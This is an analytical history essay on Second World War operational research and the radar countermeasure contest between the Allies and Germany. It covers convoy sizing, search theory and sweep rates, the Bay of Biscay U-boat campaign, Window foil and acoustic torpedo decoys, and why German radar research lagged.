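| Two convoys of 30 ships | 6 square miles | 8.7 miles | 6 | 1.4 miles |
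| One convoy of 60 ships | 12 square miles | 12.3 miles | 12 | 1.0 mile |

Doubling the number of ships in a convoy makes its perimeter only 41 per cent longer, because the perimeter grows with the square root of the area. If two convoys with six escorts each were combined, eight or nine escorts could guard the larger convoy as closely as before, and three or four would be free for other work. If all twelve stayed, each would have less water to watch.

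Suppose that U-boats are equally likely to find any convoy, and that an attack on a convoy with six escorts sinks five ships. With two small convoys, the expected loss is ten ships multiplied by the chance of being found. With one large convoy, it is half that, even if the extra escorts make no difference. If losses also fall in inverse proportion to the number of escorts, the attack sinks only two or three ships, and the expected loss is a quarter of that for two small convoys. The quarter is optimistic, since Morse and Kimball warn that the relationship breaks down with very few or very many escorts.

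Blackett knew he was asking the Navy to abandon its doctrine. Before making the recommendation, he asked himself which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic. The authorities accepted the advice, and trials with larger convoys supported it. McCue writes that losses then fell dramatically. But escorts were also becoming better trained and equipped, and more aircraft were reaching the convoys, so convoy size can explain only part of the fall.

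### Anti-aircraft fire

Blackett's first group worked on the Army's anti-aircraft guns. The gunners' first radar could not measure elevation, and the group helped the gunners turn the radar's readings into instructions for the guns. Blackett later recalled that the guns fired about 20,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed in the summer of 1940 and about 4,000 a year later.

The analysts do not deserve all the credit for this fivefold improvement, because over the same year the Army also received more radar sets and modified them to measure elevation. Separating the two causes would require comparing batteries that had the same radar but used different methods.

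The number of shells fired per aircraft destroyed can also be misleading. If gunners fire 100,000 shells and destroy five aircraft, they use 20,000 for each. If they then fire only when the radar gives them a good track, they might still destroy five with 20,000 shells, or 4,000 for each. This saves ammunition and reduces wear on the guns, but it doesn't bring down more bombers.

German aircraft were attacking British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and officials argued for nearly a year about whether to go on fitting the ships with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive and badly needed elsewhere, and they shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. Analysts then compared ships that fired at the attacking aircraft with ships that did not. They found that anti-aircraft fire spoiled the pilots' aim so much that it more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk. The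 purpose of the guns was to save the ship, so they were worth fitting even though they rarely shot down an aircraft.

The same kind of comparison could show that equipment was not worth its cost. The Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets that hung from booms and stopped some torpedoes. Analysts examined the 25 net-equipped ships that U-boats had torpedoed, only ten of which were known to have been using their nets. They estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships and their cargoes, but that fitting them had cost about twice what those were worth, so they advised against fitting any more.

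### How to search an ocean

An aircraft had to find a U-boat before it could attack. Morse's group measured how well an aircraft searched by its sweep rate, the area it effectively examined per unit of time. If an aircraft flies at v miles an hour and can spot submarines within an effective range of R miles on either side, it covers a strip 2R miles wide and v miles long in an hour, so its theoretical sweep rate is 2Rv. The effective range allows for submarines that are within sight but that lookouts miss. The width of the strip, 2R, is called the sweep width, W.

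An ordinary patrol aircraft flew at about 150 knots, and its crew could see a surfaced U-boat from about 10 miles away. The aircraft's theoretical sweep rate was 2 × 10 × 150, or 3,000 square miles an hour.

Analysts calculated the sweep rate that crews actually achieved as Q = CA/(NT), where C is the number of submarines sighted, A is the area of sea, N is the average number of submarines in it and T is the total hours flown. If aircraft fly 3,000 hours over 100,000 square miles containing five U-boats and make 45 sightings, Q is 300 square miles an hour. Because the formula allows for the size of the area and the number of submarines, analysts could use it to compare different places and months.

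Real sweep rates were often about 300, a tenth of the theoretical figure. Morse and Kimball attribute much of the gap to U-boats spending time under water, where the crews could not see them, and part of the rest to lookouts, who could spend hundreds of hours staring at an empty sea. They thought that without special practice, lookouts' performance at such a dull task could easily fall below a third of what it should be.

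In one coastal region, aircraft did about three times worse than those in two neighbouring regions. Crews there spent three-quarters of their time close to the shore and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, where an hour's flying produced ten times as many U-boat sightings. Most sightings took place near the shore simply because most of the flying did, but planners had seen this pattern and it might have persuaded them to send even more aircraft there. Morse and Kimball estimated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would have roughly doubled the number of sightings. When the command spread its flying more evenly, U-boat crews offshore soon became more cautious, but an hour there still produced about three times as many sightings as an hour near the coast.

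Sweep rates also give a formula for the chance of finding a particular submarine. Suppose the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in an area of A square miles, and aircraft search along random paths for a total of t hours. They sweep Wvt square miles in all, but some of their paths cross water they have already searched.

Cut the path into n short pieces and scatter them at random over the area, like strips of paper dropped on a table. Each piece covers Wvt/n square miles, so the chance that it misses the submarine is 1 − Wvt/(nA). The chance that all n pieces miss is (1 − Wvt/(nA))ⁿ. As the pieces become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−Wvt/A), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of finding the submarine is therefore

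P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A).

An aircraft searching 30,000 square miles at random, at the theoretical sweep rate of 3,000 square miles an hour, has about a 63 per cent chance (P) of finding its target after ten hours, when the ratio of area swept to total area (Wvt/A) is 1. A perfectly orderly search would cover every square mile once in that time and be certain of success. Another ten hours of random search raise P to 86 per cent, a much smaller gain than in the first ten. At the more realistic rate of 300 square miles an hour, P is only 9.5 per cent after ten hours and takes a hundred hours to reach 63 per cent.

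The formula assumes that the searcher does not know where to look and that the submarine does not react. The chance of finding the submarine is higher if the searcher has good information about its position, and lower if it dives when it sees an aircraft. The formula is still a useful guide to how many aircraft a patrol needs, because real searches have navigation errors and gaps and rarely match the planned pattern.

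British analysts studied how aircrews lost chances to attack U-boats. At least 60 per cent of the U-boats sighted up to May 1941 appeared to have seen the aircraft first. Under the usual cloudy sky, the underside of an aircraft received only light reflected from the sea, about a twentieth as strong as the light from the sky. Even a white aircraft therefore looked dark, and the standard black paint made it darker still. Some RAF units had already asked to use light blue, and the scientists encouraged the experiments. By the end of 1941 the aircraft had white undersides and sides.

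Radar operators also had trouble concentrating. Their efficiency peaked about a quarter of an hour into a watch, then fell quickly and stayed low after about 40 minutes. The average watch lasted well over an hour. The scientists recommended limiting watches to half an hour, but Coastal Command settled on 45 minutes.

Analysts also found that a laboratory theory of radar range was a poor guide to operations. TRE, the British radar laboratory, had calculated that range increased with the square root of an aircraft's height. Trials seemed to confirm this, so the Air Staff wanted crews to fly higher. Some squadrons objected that at greater heights, echoes from the waves hid the U-boats. Operational records showed that above 500 to 1,000 feet, the range on a U-boat grew much more slowly than the theory predicted, while the wave echoes kept growing. With the ASV radar then in use, there was little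 or no benefit in searching above 2,000 feet.

### Credit and mistakes

Most of these successes were reported by people who took part in the work. Morse and Kimball described their own group's work, and the Air Ministry's history relies mainly on reports that the British sections wrote about themselves. Such accounts naturally give more space to advice that worked. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) does not try to assign credit, because the work came from various British and American research groups, military services and civilian agencies.

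Morse and Kimball describe a command of long-range bombers attacking Japan whose crews began to spend a little over 10 per cent of their operational time on practice. Over about three months, each aircraft became roughly ten times as effective, measured by multiplying its hours of bombing, bomb load and accuracy. Morse and Kimball thought practice was the most important cause, but the command had also stripped unnecessary weight from the aircraft and changed their formations, and the weather had improved. Without a similar command that made all the other changes but did not practise, nobody can say how much of the gain came from practice.

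Some advice was wrong. Coastal Command's scientists worked hard to promote a bombsight for low-level attacks, writing instructions for it and visiting stations to help introduce it. The sight failed because it worked at only one preset height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. In 1941 the scientists had been pessimistic about a rival design, the Mark III, which came into use in 1943 and was the only successful visual sight of its kind. Crews who judged the moment of release by eye sank more U-boats than those who used a bombsight.

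### The dispute over bombers

The hardest question for the analysts was how to use long-range bombers. The RAF had built its heavy bombers to attack Germany, but similar aircraft could escort convoys, bomb U-boat bases in France or hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay. Morse and Kimball compared the antisubmarine missions by estimating how many merchant ships each one saved during the last six months of 1942.

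| Mission | Merchant ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Escorting all convoys | about 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The figure for bombing the U-boat bases shows how indirect these estimates were. About 1,100 flights sank no submarines, but they damaged repair facilities and kept U-boats in port for a total of about 15 months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one for every hundred flights. Blackett's analysis also found that bombing the bases was almost useless.

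The case for escorting threatened convoys was much stronger. Coastal Command's scientists compared days with and without air cover for convoys facing similar packs of U-boats. The convoys lost 75 ships in 43 days without cover and 24 ships in 38 days with it. At the first rate, they would have lost about 66 ships in 38 days, so the aircraft seem to have saved about 42. (The scientists' own figure was 43.) This probably overstates the benefit somewhat if bad weather kept aircraft away on days that were also dangerous for other reasons, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

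None of these figures could show whether an aircraft was more useful over the Atlantic or over Germany, because the results of the two missions had no common unit. Morse and Kimball preferred to compare the months of labour the enemy would need to replace its losses, rather than their money value, because a house and a ship might cost the same but matter very differently to a country at war. They warned that analysts could seldom get enough information to make this comparison properly.

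Blackett and Williams recommended using bombers to patrol the Bay of Biscay. Air Marshal John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in 1943, later wrote that statistics were invaluable but that nobody could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums". This was a fair objection, since the enemy could change tactics and make last year's figures useless. But commanders who ignored the calculations still had to guess the result, and their guesses were not obviously more accurate than the calculations.

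The government's anti-U-boat committee argued over the matter in March 1943. Slessor decided to strengthen the Biscay patrols without taking aircraft from convoy escort or the bombing of Germany. The patrols did well that summer, although their night searches never became as efficient as the scientists had predicted. McCue judges the forecasts more right than wrong. He adds that the Allies came close to the best use of the aircraft only because the United States insisted on how they should use American-built bombers.

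The same scientists, using similar methods, had far more influence over depth charges and convoys. In those cases they could take their results to an authority that controlled the operation and could try the change itself. Moving bombers away from Germany, by contrast, meant taking aircraft from one part of the RAF for another, and it called into question a strategy that senior commanders had defended for years. Morse and Kimball thought their convoy study would have had no effect if they had sent it to anyone except the people who controlled the convoys.

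## How did each side answer the other's inventions, and how quickly?

The Bay of Biscay is the best place to measure how quickly each side answered the other's inventions, because aircraft and U-boats fought the same contest there for more than two years and both sides kept records. U-boats from ports in occupied France had to cross the Bay to reach the Atlantic convoys, and they surfaced on the way to recharge their batteries. British aircraft began patrolling the Bay in September 1941 to catch them on the surface.

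By December the U-boats had learned to surface only at night. The patrol aircraft carried metric ASV radar, with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, but it was no help over the last mile of an attack because the set could not switch from sending to receiving fast enough to pick up such a close echo. The crew could not see a dark submarine either. Humphrey Leigh, an RAF squadron leader, heard of the problem in the autumn of 1940 and developed a searchlight to fit under the aircraft. McCue says that Leigh worked outside official channels and that the RAF at first preferred a rival light, which tended to dazzle its own user. In August 1941 Leigh got permission to turn his prototype into a production model, and bombers with Leigh Lights began night patrols in June 1942.

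### Listening for radar

The Germans answered with a receiver that warned a U-boat when radar was searching for it. The radar pulse that reaches the U-boat weakens with the square of the distance, but the echo that returns to the aircraft weakens with the fourth power. If the aircraft is twice as far away, the pulse is a quarter as strong and the echo a sixteenth as strong. In principle, the U-boat can therefore detect the radar before the aircraft detects the U-boat.

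The radar operator also has some advantages. He knows the exact wavelength and direction of the signal he is waiting for, while the U-boat's operator has to search for both. False alarms are also worse for the U-boat. An aircraft loses a few minutes investigating a false contact, but a U-boat that dives at every suspicious signal cannot charge its batteries.

Coastal Command suspected as early as August 1941 that U-boats were listening for its radar, because aircraft without ASV radar were making more sightings. To test this, it had aircraft off Brest switch off their radar on alternate weeks. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's study, reports three contacts in 528 hours with the radar off and eight in 541 hours with it on. Eleven contacts are too few to prove that radar helped, but they gave no sign that it was driving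 U-boats away. Later intelligence confirmed that the Germans did not yet have a receiver that could detect the radar.

U-boats got a radar search receiver soon after the Leigh Light appeared. German engineers had an ASV set from a bomber that had crashed in Tunisia in the spring of 1942, and they adapted a French receiver to detect its waves. They named it Metox after one of the firms that made it. McCue's text dates its first use to September 1942, though the chronology in the same book has U-boats receiving it from July, with the last sets installed by December. McCue gives its range as 10 to 15 miles. *German Search Receivers and Radar*, a US Navy history that draws on decoded U-boat messages, puts it at about six. Either range would have been enough to warn a U-boat, since metric ASV could realistically detect a submarine at about five miles.

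The table groups McCue's monthly figures into five stages. The sweep rates, which allow for the number of U-boats in the Bay, come from the same figures and use German records of U-boat movements.

| Stage | Flying hours | Sightings | U-boats sunk | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Leigh Light, January to May 1942 | 3,050 | 38 | 0 | 350 |
| Leigh Light and metric ASV, June to September 1942 | 13,650 | 122 | 3 | 230 |
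| Metox, October 1942 to January 1943 | 15,230 | 61 | 1 | 60 |
| Centimetric ASV, February to July 1943 | 33,150 | 365 | 27 | 140 |
| U-boats staying submerged, August 1943 to January 1944 | 39,000 | 84 | 13 | 30 |

The first sweep rate depends on only 38 sightings. McCue suspects that decoded German messages guided some of the aircraft in January 1942, and that some crews were already using the Leigh Light in May. The table therefore can't show how much the light improved the search.

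The sweep rate fell by about three-quarters after Metox came into use, but Metox may not have caused all of the fall. Winter was coming, and similar falls occurred where Metox could not have been the cause. Around Trinidad, the sweep rate of aircraft using radar fell from 507 square miles an hour in August 1942 to 114 in January, while the rate for aircraft not using radar fell from 526 to 97. Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that the Leigh Light had frightened U-boat crews into surfacing by day, when they were easier to see, and that Metox gave them the confidence to surface at night again. McCue later adjusted the Biscay figures for the seasons and found that the length of the day explained only 14 per cent of the variation in the sweep rate. Something other than winter was therefore clearly reducing the rate in the Bay, though the crews' morale may have been part of it.

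### The wrong diagnosis

Centimetric ASV came into use in February and March 1943. Metox could not detect its 10-centimetre waves, so U-boats lost their warning. Some commanders reported night attacks by aircraft "without radar". On 7 March, Hartenstein, the commander of *U-156*, more accurately reported a new kind of radar and called Metox useless, but his superiors pursued other explanations for the next six months.

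According to the US Navy history, German engineers first thought that the radar now produced a tone too high to hear in headphones, so they added a visual indicator, the "Magic Eye", to Metox. By chance, some naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were using such signals, and the Magic Eye detected them. The engineers seem to have believed for a couple of months that they had solved the problem.

Next the Germans suspected infrared detectors, because crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft. They covered U-boats in paint meant to absorb infrared. McCue reports that the British learned of this suspicion and planted false evidence to support it, and that the paint made the submarines easier to detect by radar.

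In the summer, the Germans came to suspect Metox itself, which gave off radio waves. Their tests showed that another receiver could detect it from 30 miles away, and a British prisoner told them that aircraft homed on it from much farther. A signal of 13 August, preserved in *Enclosure to the Kriegstagebuch of "U-230"*, part of that submarine's war diary, banned Metox in all sea areas. The Allies had in fact looked into homing on these receivers but had given up the idea because it was too difficult from an aircraft.

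Each wrong theory fitted some of the evidence, so the engineers needed a way to rule theories out, and a test like Coastal Command's might have provided one. If U-boats had switched off Metox on alternate weeks and aircraft had still found them just as often, the receiver could not have been the cause.

The Luftwaffe gained evidence of 10-centimetre radar in February 1943, when a British bomber carrying an H2S bombing radar came down near Rotterdam. Sternhell and Thorndike, who date the capture to March, say that German scientists soon worked out how the set performed, but that the U-boat command did not realise until September that aircraft were using such waves against its submarines. Sternhell and Thorndike could not explain the delay. McCue quotes Morse and Kimball, who suspected a "criminal lack of liaison" between the German air and naval technical staffs.

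Naxos, a receiver that could detect centimetric radar, reached U-boats in October 1943. It broke down often and had a very short range, and the crew had to mount the aerial after surfacing and remove it before diving. The commander of *U-625* died at sea after his crew had trouble removing the aerial before a crash dive. The US Navy history credits a new aerial with making Naxos effective in February 1944, while Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective receivers to April. Germany therefore took 12 to 14 months to produce a good receiver, including about seven months to identify the problem.

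### What the delay cost

McCue used a mathematical model of U-boats moving between port, the Bay and the Atlantic to estimate what would have happened if Naxos had come into use in April 1943 instead of October. In the model, U-boats would have sunk 1,714 merchant ships over the 25 months from January 1942 instead of 1,707, so the delay made little difference to sinkings.

This is surprisingly few, mainly because the French ports could not repair U-boats fast enough. A U-boat that survived the trip home joined a long queue for the dockyard, so saving it did not quickly put another U-boat into the Atlantic. The estimate also covers only the effect of Naxos in the Bay. An early receiver might have helped U-boats near convoys, where aircraft also used centimetric radar.

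The way U-boats crossed the Bay mattered more. In April 1943 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, ordered crews to surface by day and fight off aircraft with anti-aircraft guns. In June he had them cross in groups, since one aircraft carried only enough weapons to destroy a single U-boat. The British replied by flying in loose formation, so an aircraft that found a group could call in the others. In July aircraft sank 13 U-boats in the Bay, the most of any month. They sank 44 there in the 25 months, 24 of them between May and July 1943.

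Dönitz then ordered crews to stay under water as much as possible. McCue judges this the most effective German innovation in the Bay, and it required no new equipment. Sightings also fell partly because Dönitz cut back operations in August, after losing the tanker submarines that refuelled U-boats at sea.

U-boats crossed the Bay more slowly when they stayed submerged. By one wartime estimate, a U-boat that spent 21 hours on the surface could cross in 42 hours, but one that spent only 13 hours on the surface needed about 125. The longer crossing left less time for attacking ships. McCue estimates that U-boats would have sunk fewer merchant ships if they had always crossed mostly submerged, and 115 more if they had always crossed on the surface and accepted the losses. (The text has the first difference as almost 40, but the totals printed with it differ by 139.) The second estimate does not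 consider whether crews would have kept sailing on those terms.

The patrols could therefore protect merchant ships even if they sank no U-boats. They also took less labour per U-boat sunk than the Germans needed to build one. McCue puts the effort at 33 hours of labour for each hour of flying, or about 78,000 for each U-boat sunk, while building a U-boat took at least 250,000. Naxos and the new tactics eventually countered centimetric ASV, but it had been useful until then. McCue criticises the belief that an innovation is not worth making because the enemy will find an answer to it, since a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one.

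### Overreacting to the answer

Allied airmen also misjudged a new device. When reports of Naxos reached them in December 1943, several squadrons turned their radar off. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated from earlier months that aircraft should have made 149 night contacts over the Bay from October to January. Aircraft sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable U-boats disappeared from the radar before the crew could see them. Turning radar off was a mistake, because even if Naxos caused the whole shortfall, almost a third of the U-boats were still visible when the aircraft arrived, and radar searched several times as fast as the human eye under most conditions.

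A better idea was to make the radar seem to be going away. Engineers designed a device called Vixen, which steadily reduced the radar's power as the aircraft approached. Suppose the power falls in proportion to the cube of the distance. The pulse that reaches the U-boat is proportional to the power divided by the square of the distance, so it gets weaker as the aircraft closes in. The echo is proportional to the power divided by the fourth power of the distance, so it still gets stronger. If the aircraft goes from 15 miles to five, the U-boat's signal falls to a third while the echo triples. But Vixen worked only if the radar first found the U-boat at 15 miles or more, which it did less than half the time. Production was also slow, and Vixen was never properly tested in operations.

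Germany did much better when it recognised a threat early. In January 1944 a bomber with a 3-centimetre radar crashed in Berlin. German engineers assumed that the Allies would soon use the same wavelength against U-boats, and immediately began work on a receiver. Germany began installing the new aerials, called Tunis, in late spring, before 3-centimetre radar had achieved much at sea. But few crews relied on Tunis, because by then they had the snorkel, a tube that let a submarine run its diesel engines just below the surface. A snorkel cut the range at which radar could find a U-boat to about a third, and its small echo often disappeared among the echoes from the waves.

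### H2S over Germany

H2S radar used a rotating beam to draw a rough map of the ground beneath a bomber, so crews could find a city through cloud or darkness. Some British officials had wanted the first centimetric radar sets to go to aircraft that hunted submarines, partly because those aircraft were less likely to lose one where the Germans could find it. The officials were overruled, and Germany captured an H2S set almost as soon as the RAF began using it.

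Copying the captured radar was slow because German industry had to learn to make magnetrons, receivers and other microwave parts in quantity. Berlin, a German night fighter radar that used this technology, reached a few aircraft only in the spring of 1945, about two years after the crash near Rotterdam.

Listening for H2S was easier, and by the winter of 1943–44 German night fighters were carrying a version of Naxos that showed the direction of a bomber's H2S radar. A fighter could follow the signal towards a bomber its crew could not see. The RAF could reduce the danger by telling bomber crews to leave H2S off for most of the flight, but the crews then lost much of its help with navigation.

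### Foil strips

The simplest countermeasure of the air war was a bundle of foil strips, which the British called Window and the Americans called chaff. Radio waves drive an electric current back and forth along a metal strip, which makes the strip send out waves of its own. The effect is strongest when the strip is about half a wavelength long. Würzburg, the German radar that directed guns and guided fighters, used 53-centimetre waves, so the best length was about 27 centimetres.

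A single strip can give a large echo for its size. Averaged over all orientations, a strip of the right length reflects about as much as a target with an area of 0.15λ², where λ is the wavelength. At 53 centimetres that is about 0.04 square metres, so about a thousand strips can imitate a bomber if its echo is equivalent to 40 square metres. A few hundred aircraft dropping a bundle every minute would fill the screen with false bombers.

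Britain had developed Window, strips of foil that confused radar, by late 1941 but did not use it until July 1943. Germany also held back its own version, Düppel. Each side feared that the other would copy the idea, since anyone who found the strips on the ground could see how they worked and make more. British commanders also knew that foil would confuse their own air defence radar if German bombers returned in large numbers.

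Whether a country should use foil first depended on which side was doing more bombing. Suppose foil saves two aircraft for every hundred flights. A country that makes 5,000 flights a month saves 100 aircraft. If its enemy copies the foil and flies as often, the enemy also saves 100, and the first country gains nothing on balance. If the enemy makes only 500 flights, it saves ten. By the summer of 1943 Britain was sending far more bombers to Germany than Germany was sending to Britain, so it had much less to lose if Germany copied the foil. Germany did drop foil over England that autumn, but it had few bombers to protect.

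The RAF first used Window, strips of radar-reflecting foil, in a raid on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, compared with nearly 5 per cent in its recent campaign against the Ruhr. German controllers had been using radar to guide each night fighter to a single bomber, and they could no longer tell bombers from foil.

The Germans' first answer to Window took about a month. In Wild Boar, single-seat fighters waited over the target and looked for bombers against the searchlights and fires. The Luftwaffe had tried this early in July, before it knew about Window, so it only had to expand the tactic. In Tame Boar, controllers broadcast the position of the whole bomber stream, and fighters joined it and searched for targets themselves. On 23 August the RAF lost 56 of 727 aircraft in a raid on Berlin. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than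 Hamburg, so comparing the two loss rates is not a fair test of the tactics, but Window had clearly not disabled the defences.

The Luftwaffe then introduced SN-2, a night fighter radar with a wavelength of a little over three metres. The short foil strips had almost no effect on it. SN-2 began reaching squadrons in the autumn of 1943 and was in wide use early the next year. The British did not learn its wavelength until July 1944, when a German crew landed a night fighter in England by mistake. They then quickly switched to longer strips. As with the German navy's trouble with centimetric ASV, most of the delay came from not knowing what to counter.

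### Preparing an answer early

The Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard University did most of the research on radar countermeasures in the United States. Frederick Terman, a radio engineer from Stanford University, directed the laboratory, which grew to about 800 staff. Its engineers developed foil, receivers that could search for unfamiliar signals, and transmitters called jammers that drown out an echo with noise.

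A jammer works only if it covers the enemy's wavelength. Engineers can design one to cover a wide range of wavelengths before they know which the enemy will choose, and crews can tune it once listening aircraft have found the signal. If a countermeasure takes 12 months to produce and work on it starts eight months before the enemy's device appears, it will be ready four months after the device does.

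Listening flights could also show that no answer was needed. American aircraft searched for signals from the radar that some U-boats carried and heard almost nothing, because captains seldom switched it on for fear of giving away their position. Some early work will always go to waste, as much of the German work on Tunis did. A large laboratory could absorb this waste more easily than a small team working on one urgent problem at a time.

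### The acoustic torpedo

The Allies answered Germany's acoustic torpedo quickly because they had done most of the work before the first attacks. The torpedo had underwater microphones in its nose and steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's study, the Allies knew by early 1943 that the torpedo was in production and were already working on similar ones.

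A ship could defend itself by slowing down. It was so much quieter at seven knots than at 15 that the torpedo could detect it from only a fifth of the distance. But a slow ship was an easier target for ordinary torpedoes, so engineers looked for a decoy. They already had a suitable noisemaker for setting off acoustic mines, made of two steel bars that banged together as a ship towed them through the water. By July 1943, the United States was producing a version for use against torpedoes.

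A ship could tow this noisemaker about 200 yards behind it. If the noisemaker is 12 decibels louder than the ship, its sound pressure is four times as great. Sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, so the noisemaker sounds as loud from 200 yards away as the ship does from 50. A torpedo would therefore have to come very close to the ship's propellers before their sound could draw it away from the noisemaker.

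U-boats first used the acoustic torpedo in force on 20–22 September 1943, against two convoys in the North Atlantic. They sank three escorts and six merchant ships. Acoustic torpedoes hit at least two of the sunken escorts and damaged another escort. A German report claimed 12 escorts sunk. Escort ships had noisemakers by the end of the year. Work on them took about a year, but only about three months of it came after the attack.

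The British worried that a torpedo might pass over one noisemaker and carry on to the ship, so they towed two side by side. The Americans chose a single noisemaker, which was much easier to handle. When they tested torpedoes from a captured U-boat in October 1944, one noisemaker gave good protection over 20 runs, mainly because the torpedoes swung widely from side to side as they approached it. Nobody could explain the swing until after the war, so the Americans' choice was partly lucky.

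By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had counted 51 probable hits by acoustic torpedoes, seven of them on ships towing a noisemaker as a decoy. These figures don't give a success rate, because the Allies seldom knew about the torpedoes that missed. The noisemaker also interfered with the escort's own search for submarines.

### Comparing the delays

The table measures each delay from the first operational use of a device to an answer that worked in the field. Some dates are known only to the nearest season.

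| Side answering | Enemy device | Working answer | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Leigh Light with metric ASV, June 1942 | Metox, September to December 1942 | 3–6 |
| Germany | Centimetric ASV, February 1943 | Staying submerged, August 1943 | 6 |
| Germany | Centimetric ASV, February 1943 | Effective Naxos, February to April 1944 | 12–14 |
| Germany | H2S, early 1943 | Homing receivers, winter of 1943–44 | about 12 |
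| Germany | Window, July 1943 | New fighter tactics, August 1943 | 1 |
| Germany | Window, July 1943 | SN-2, autumn 1943 to early 1944 | 3–6 |
| Allies | Metox, September 1942 | Centimetric ASV, February 1943 | 5 |
| Allies | Acoustic torpedo, September 1943 | Towed noisemaker, by about January 1944 | 3–4 |
| Allies | SN-2, autumn 1943 | Longer foil, July 1944 | about 9 |
| Allies | Snorkel, early 1944 | No reliable radar answer by May 1945 | over 15 |

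The Allies quickly countered the acoustic torpedo but were slow to counter SN-2 and the snorkel. Germany responded fastest when it could change its tactics, as it did after Window, and slowest when it misunderstood the threat. It also began work on a countermeasure to 3-centimetre radar before U-boats had much need of one. These cases don't show that the Allies were generally quicker to respond.

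The Allied advantage in the Bay came more from already having the next device in development. British scientists had been working on centimetric radar since before the war's first summer, long before Metox existed, so the five months in the table do not show how long it took to invent an answer. The Office of the Secretary of Defense finds that the British assumed German scientists were highly competent and so kept planning for the next development in radar, while the Germans were confident of their lead.

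The comparison can change depending on what counts as a first use. Aircraft had carried metric ASV since early 1941, and if the count starts then, Germany took more than a year and a half to answer it. In McCue's statistical analysis of the Bay, which has similar limits, a new device or tactic helped the side that introduced it for an average of one to two months before the sweep rate swung back. McCue also found some evidence that the British innovated on a shorter cycle than the Germans, but considers it too weak to rely on.

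There are so few cases that a single one can decide which side looks faster. The four German answers that used new equipment took about eight and a half months on average. The Allied average is about six months if the snorkel is excluded and at least eight if it is included.

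## Why did Germany and Japan fall behind?

Germany and Japan experimented with centimetric radar before Britain had the cavity magnetron. In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold, of the German navy's signals research division, tried to detect ships with 13.5-centimetre waves. In 1939 the Japanese navy detected ships up to five kilometres away with a 10-centimetre set. Both countries had the idea and scientists able to work on it, so something else must explain why the Allies overtook them.

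### How Germany lost its lead

Kühnhold's transmitter was too weak to be useful. Wilhelm Runge, an engineer at the radio company Telefunken, thought the idea utopian and refused to collaborate, so the navy gave the work to a new firm, GEMA, which used longer waves to get more range. Flachowsky (2005), in *Der Bevollmächtigte für Hochfrequenzforschung des Reichsforschungsrates*, reports that by 1938 GEMA was producing Freya, an early warning radar that could detect aircraft up to 120 kilometres away. GEMA also made Seetakt, the first operational naval radar.

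In January 1939 German officials decided to concentrate on longer wavelengths, which ended most centimetric research. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the decision to a shortage of technical staff and the lack of a powerful microwave source. Flachowsky adds that shorter waves seemed to reduce a radar's range, and that engineers saw about 50 centimetres as a good compromise between range and precision. As late as 1942, Runge believed centimetric waves were no use for radar.

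The decision was reasonable at the time, since British engineers had no strong source of microwaves either. But Britain had a more pressing reason to keep looking, because it needed radar for its night fighters, while German forces were planning to attack and were less interested in defensive radar. Even so, Britain nearly dropped the work in 1940.

In early 1941, Germany passed up another chance to develop shorter-wavelength radar. General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the night fighters, asked Telefunken for an airborne radar, and Runge proposed a 20-centimetre set. Officials told him there was no time to experiment and that he should use the company's experience with 50-centimetre radar. The resulting radar entered service in February 1942, but its range was short, and the Luftwaffe sent many of the sets back.

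### Secrets between the services

The German navy did not tell the Luftwaffe that it had an excellent radar for detecting aircraft. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, learned of it at a demonstration in July 1938 and was furious. The navy replied that the Luftwaffe could invent its own.

The Luftwaffe ordered some Freya sets anyway. By the summer of 1939 both services were pressing GEMA to produce faster, according to von Kroge's history of the firm, and the navy spent much of the war trying to stop the Luftwaffe from buying from the firm. Flachowsky notes that GEMA's small capacity helped keep the navy's own radar at its 1939 standard for a long time, and that U-boats at first had no radar.

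Secrecy also made the equipment harder to use. When the radar on the battleship *Graf Spee* failed in October 1939, the repair took a week because the navy had not allowed manuals or circuit diagrams on board. According to NavWeaps' *German Naval Radar*, the navy trusted its optical instruments, taught young officers nothing about radar, and discouraged the use of radar because an enemy could trace the signals. Captains of German surface raiders nevertheless often used it to find convoys and supply ships.

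The Luftwaffe's signals section had little contact with civilian researchers. When Runge explained to General Ernst Udet that radar could find an aircraft at night or in fog, Udet reportedly complained that it would "take all the fun out of flying".

### Centralising the research

By the end of 1941, British bombing had exposed the weaknesses of German air defence. The Luftwaffe put General Wolfgang Martini in charge of coordinating radar, and Leo Brandt of Telefunken drew up a joint programme for industry, the forces and researchers. Germany also recalled about 1,500 radio technicians from the front.

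In June 1942 Hitler ordered a reorganisation of the Reich Research Council, which funded much of the country's scientific work, and put Göring in charge. The decree's stated purpose was to direct research "towards the desired targets" (Hentschel, 1996, *The Führer’s Decree on the Reich Research Council*). But the ministries and services refused to give up their independence, so the council could coordinate their research but not control it. In November, 29 months after the United States created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), Göring appointed Hans Plendl, a radio scientist, to coordinate all radar research.

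Plendl reported a year later that, when he took over, German research capacity in the field was about a tenth of the Allies' and was spread over about 100 laboratories. He was reporting on his own performance, so he had a reason to stress how bad things had been. Flachowsky argues that Plendl and his successor, Abraham Esau, got the armed services, industry and research institutes to share problems and results. Much of the evidence is that they belonged to the right committees, which doesn't prove the committees achieved much.

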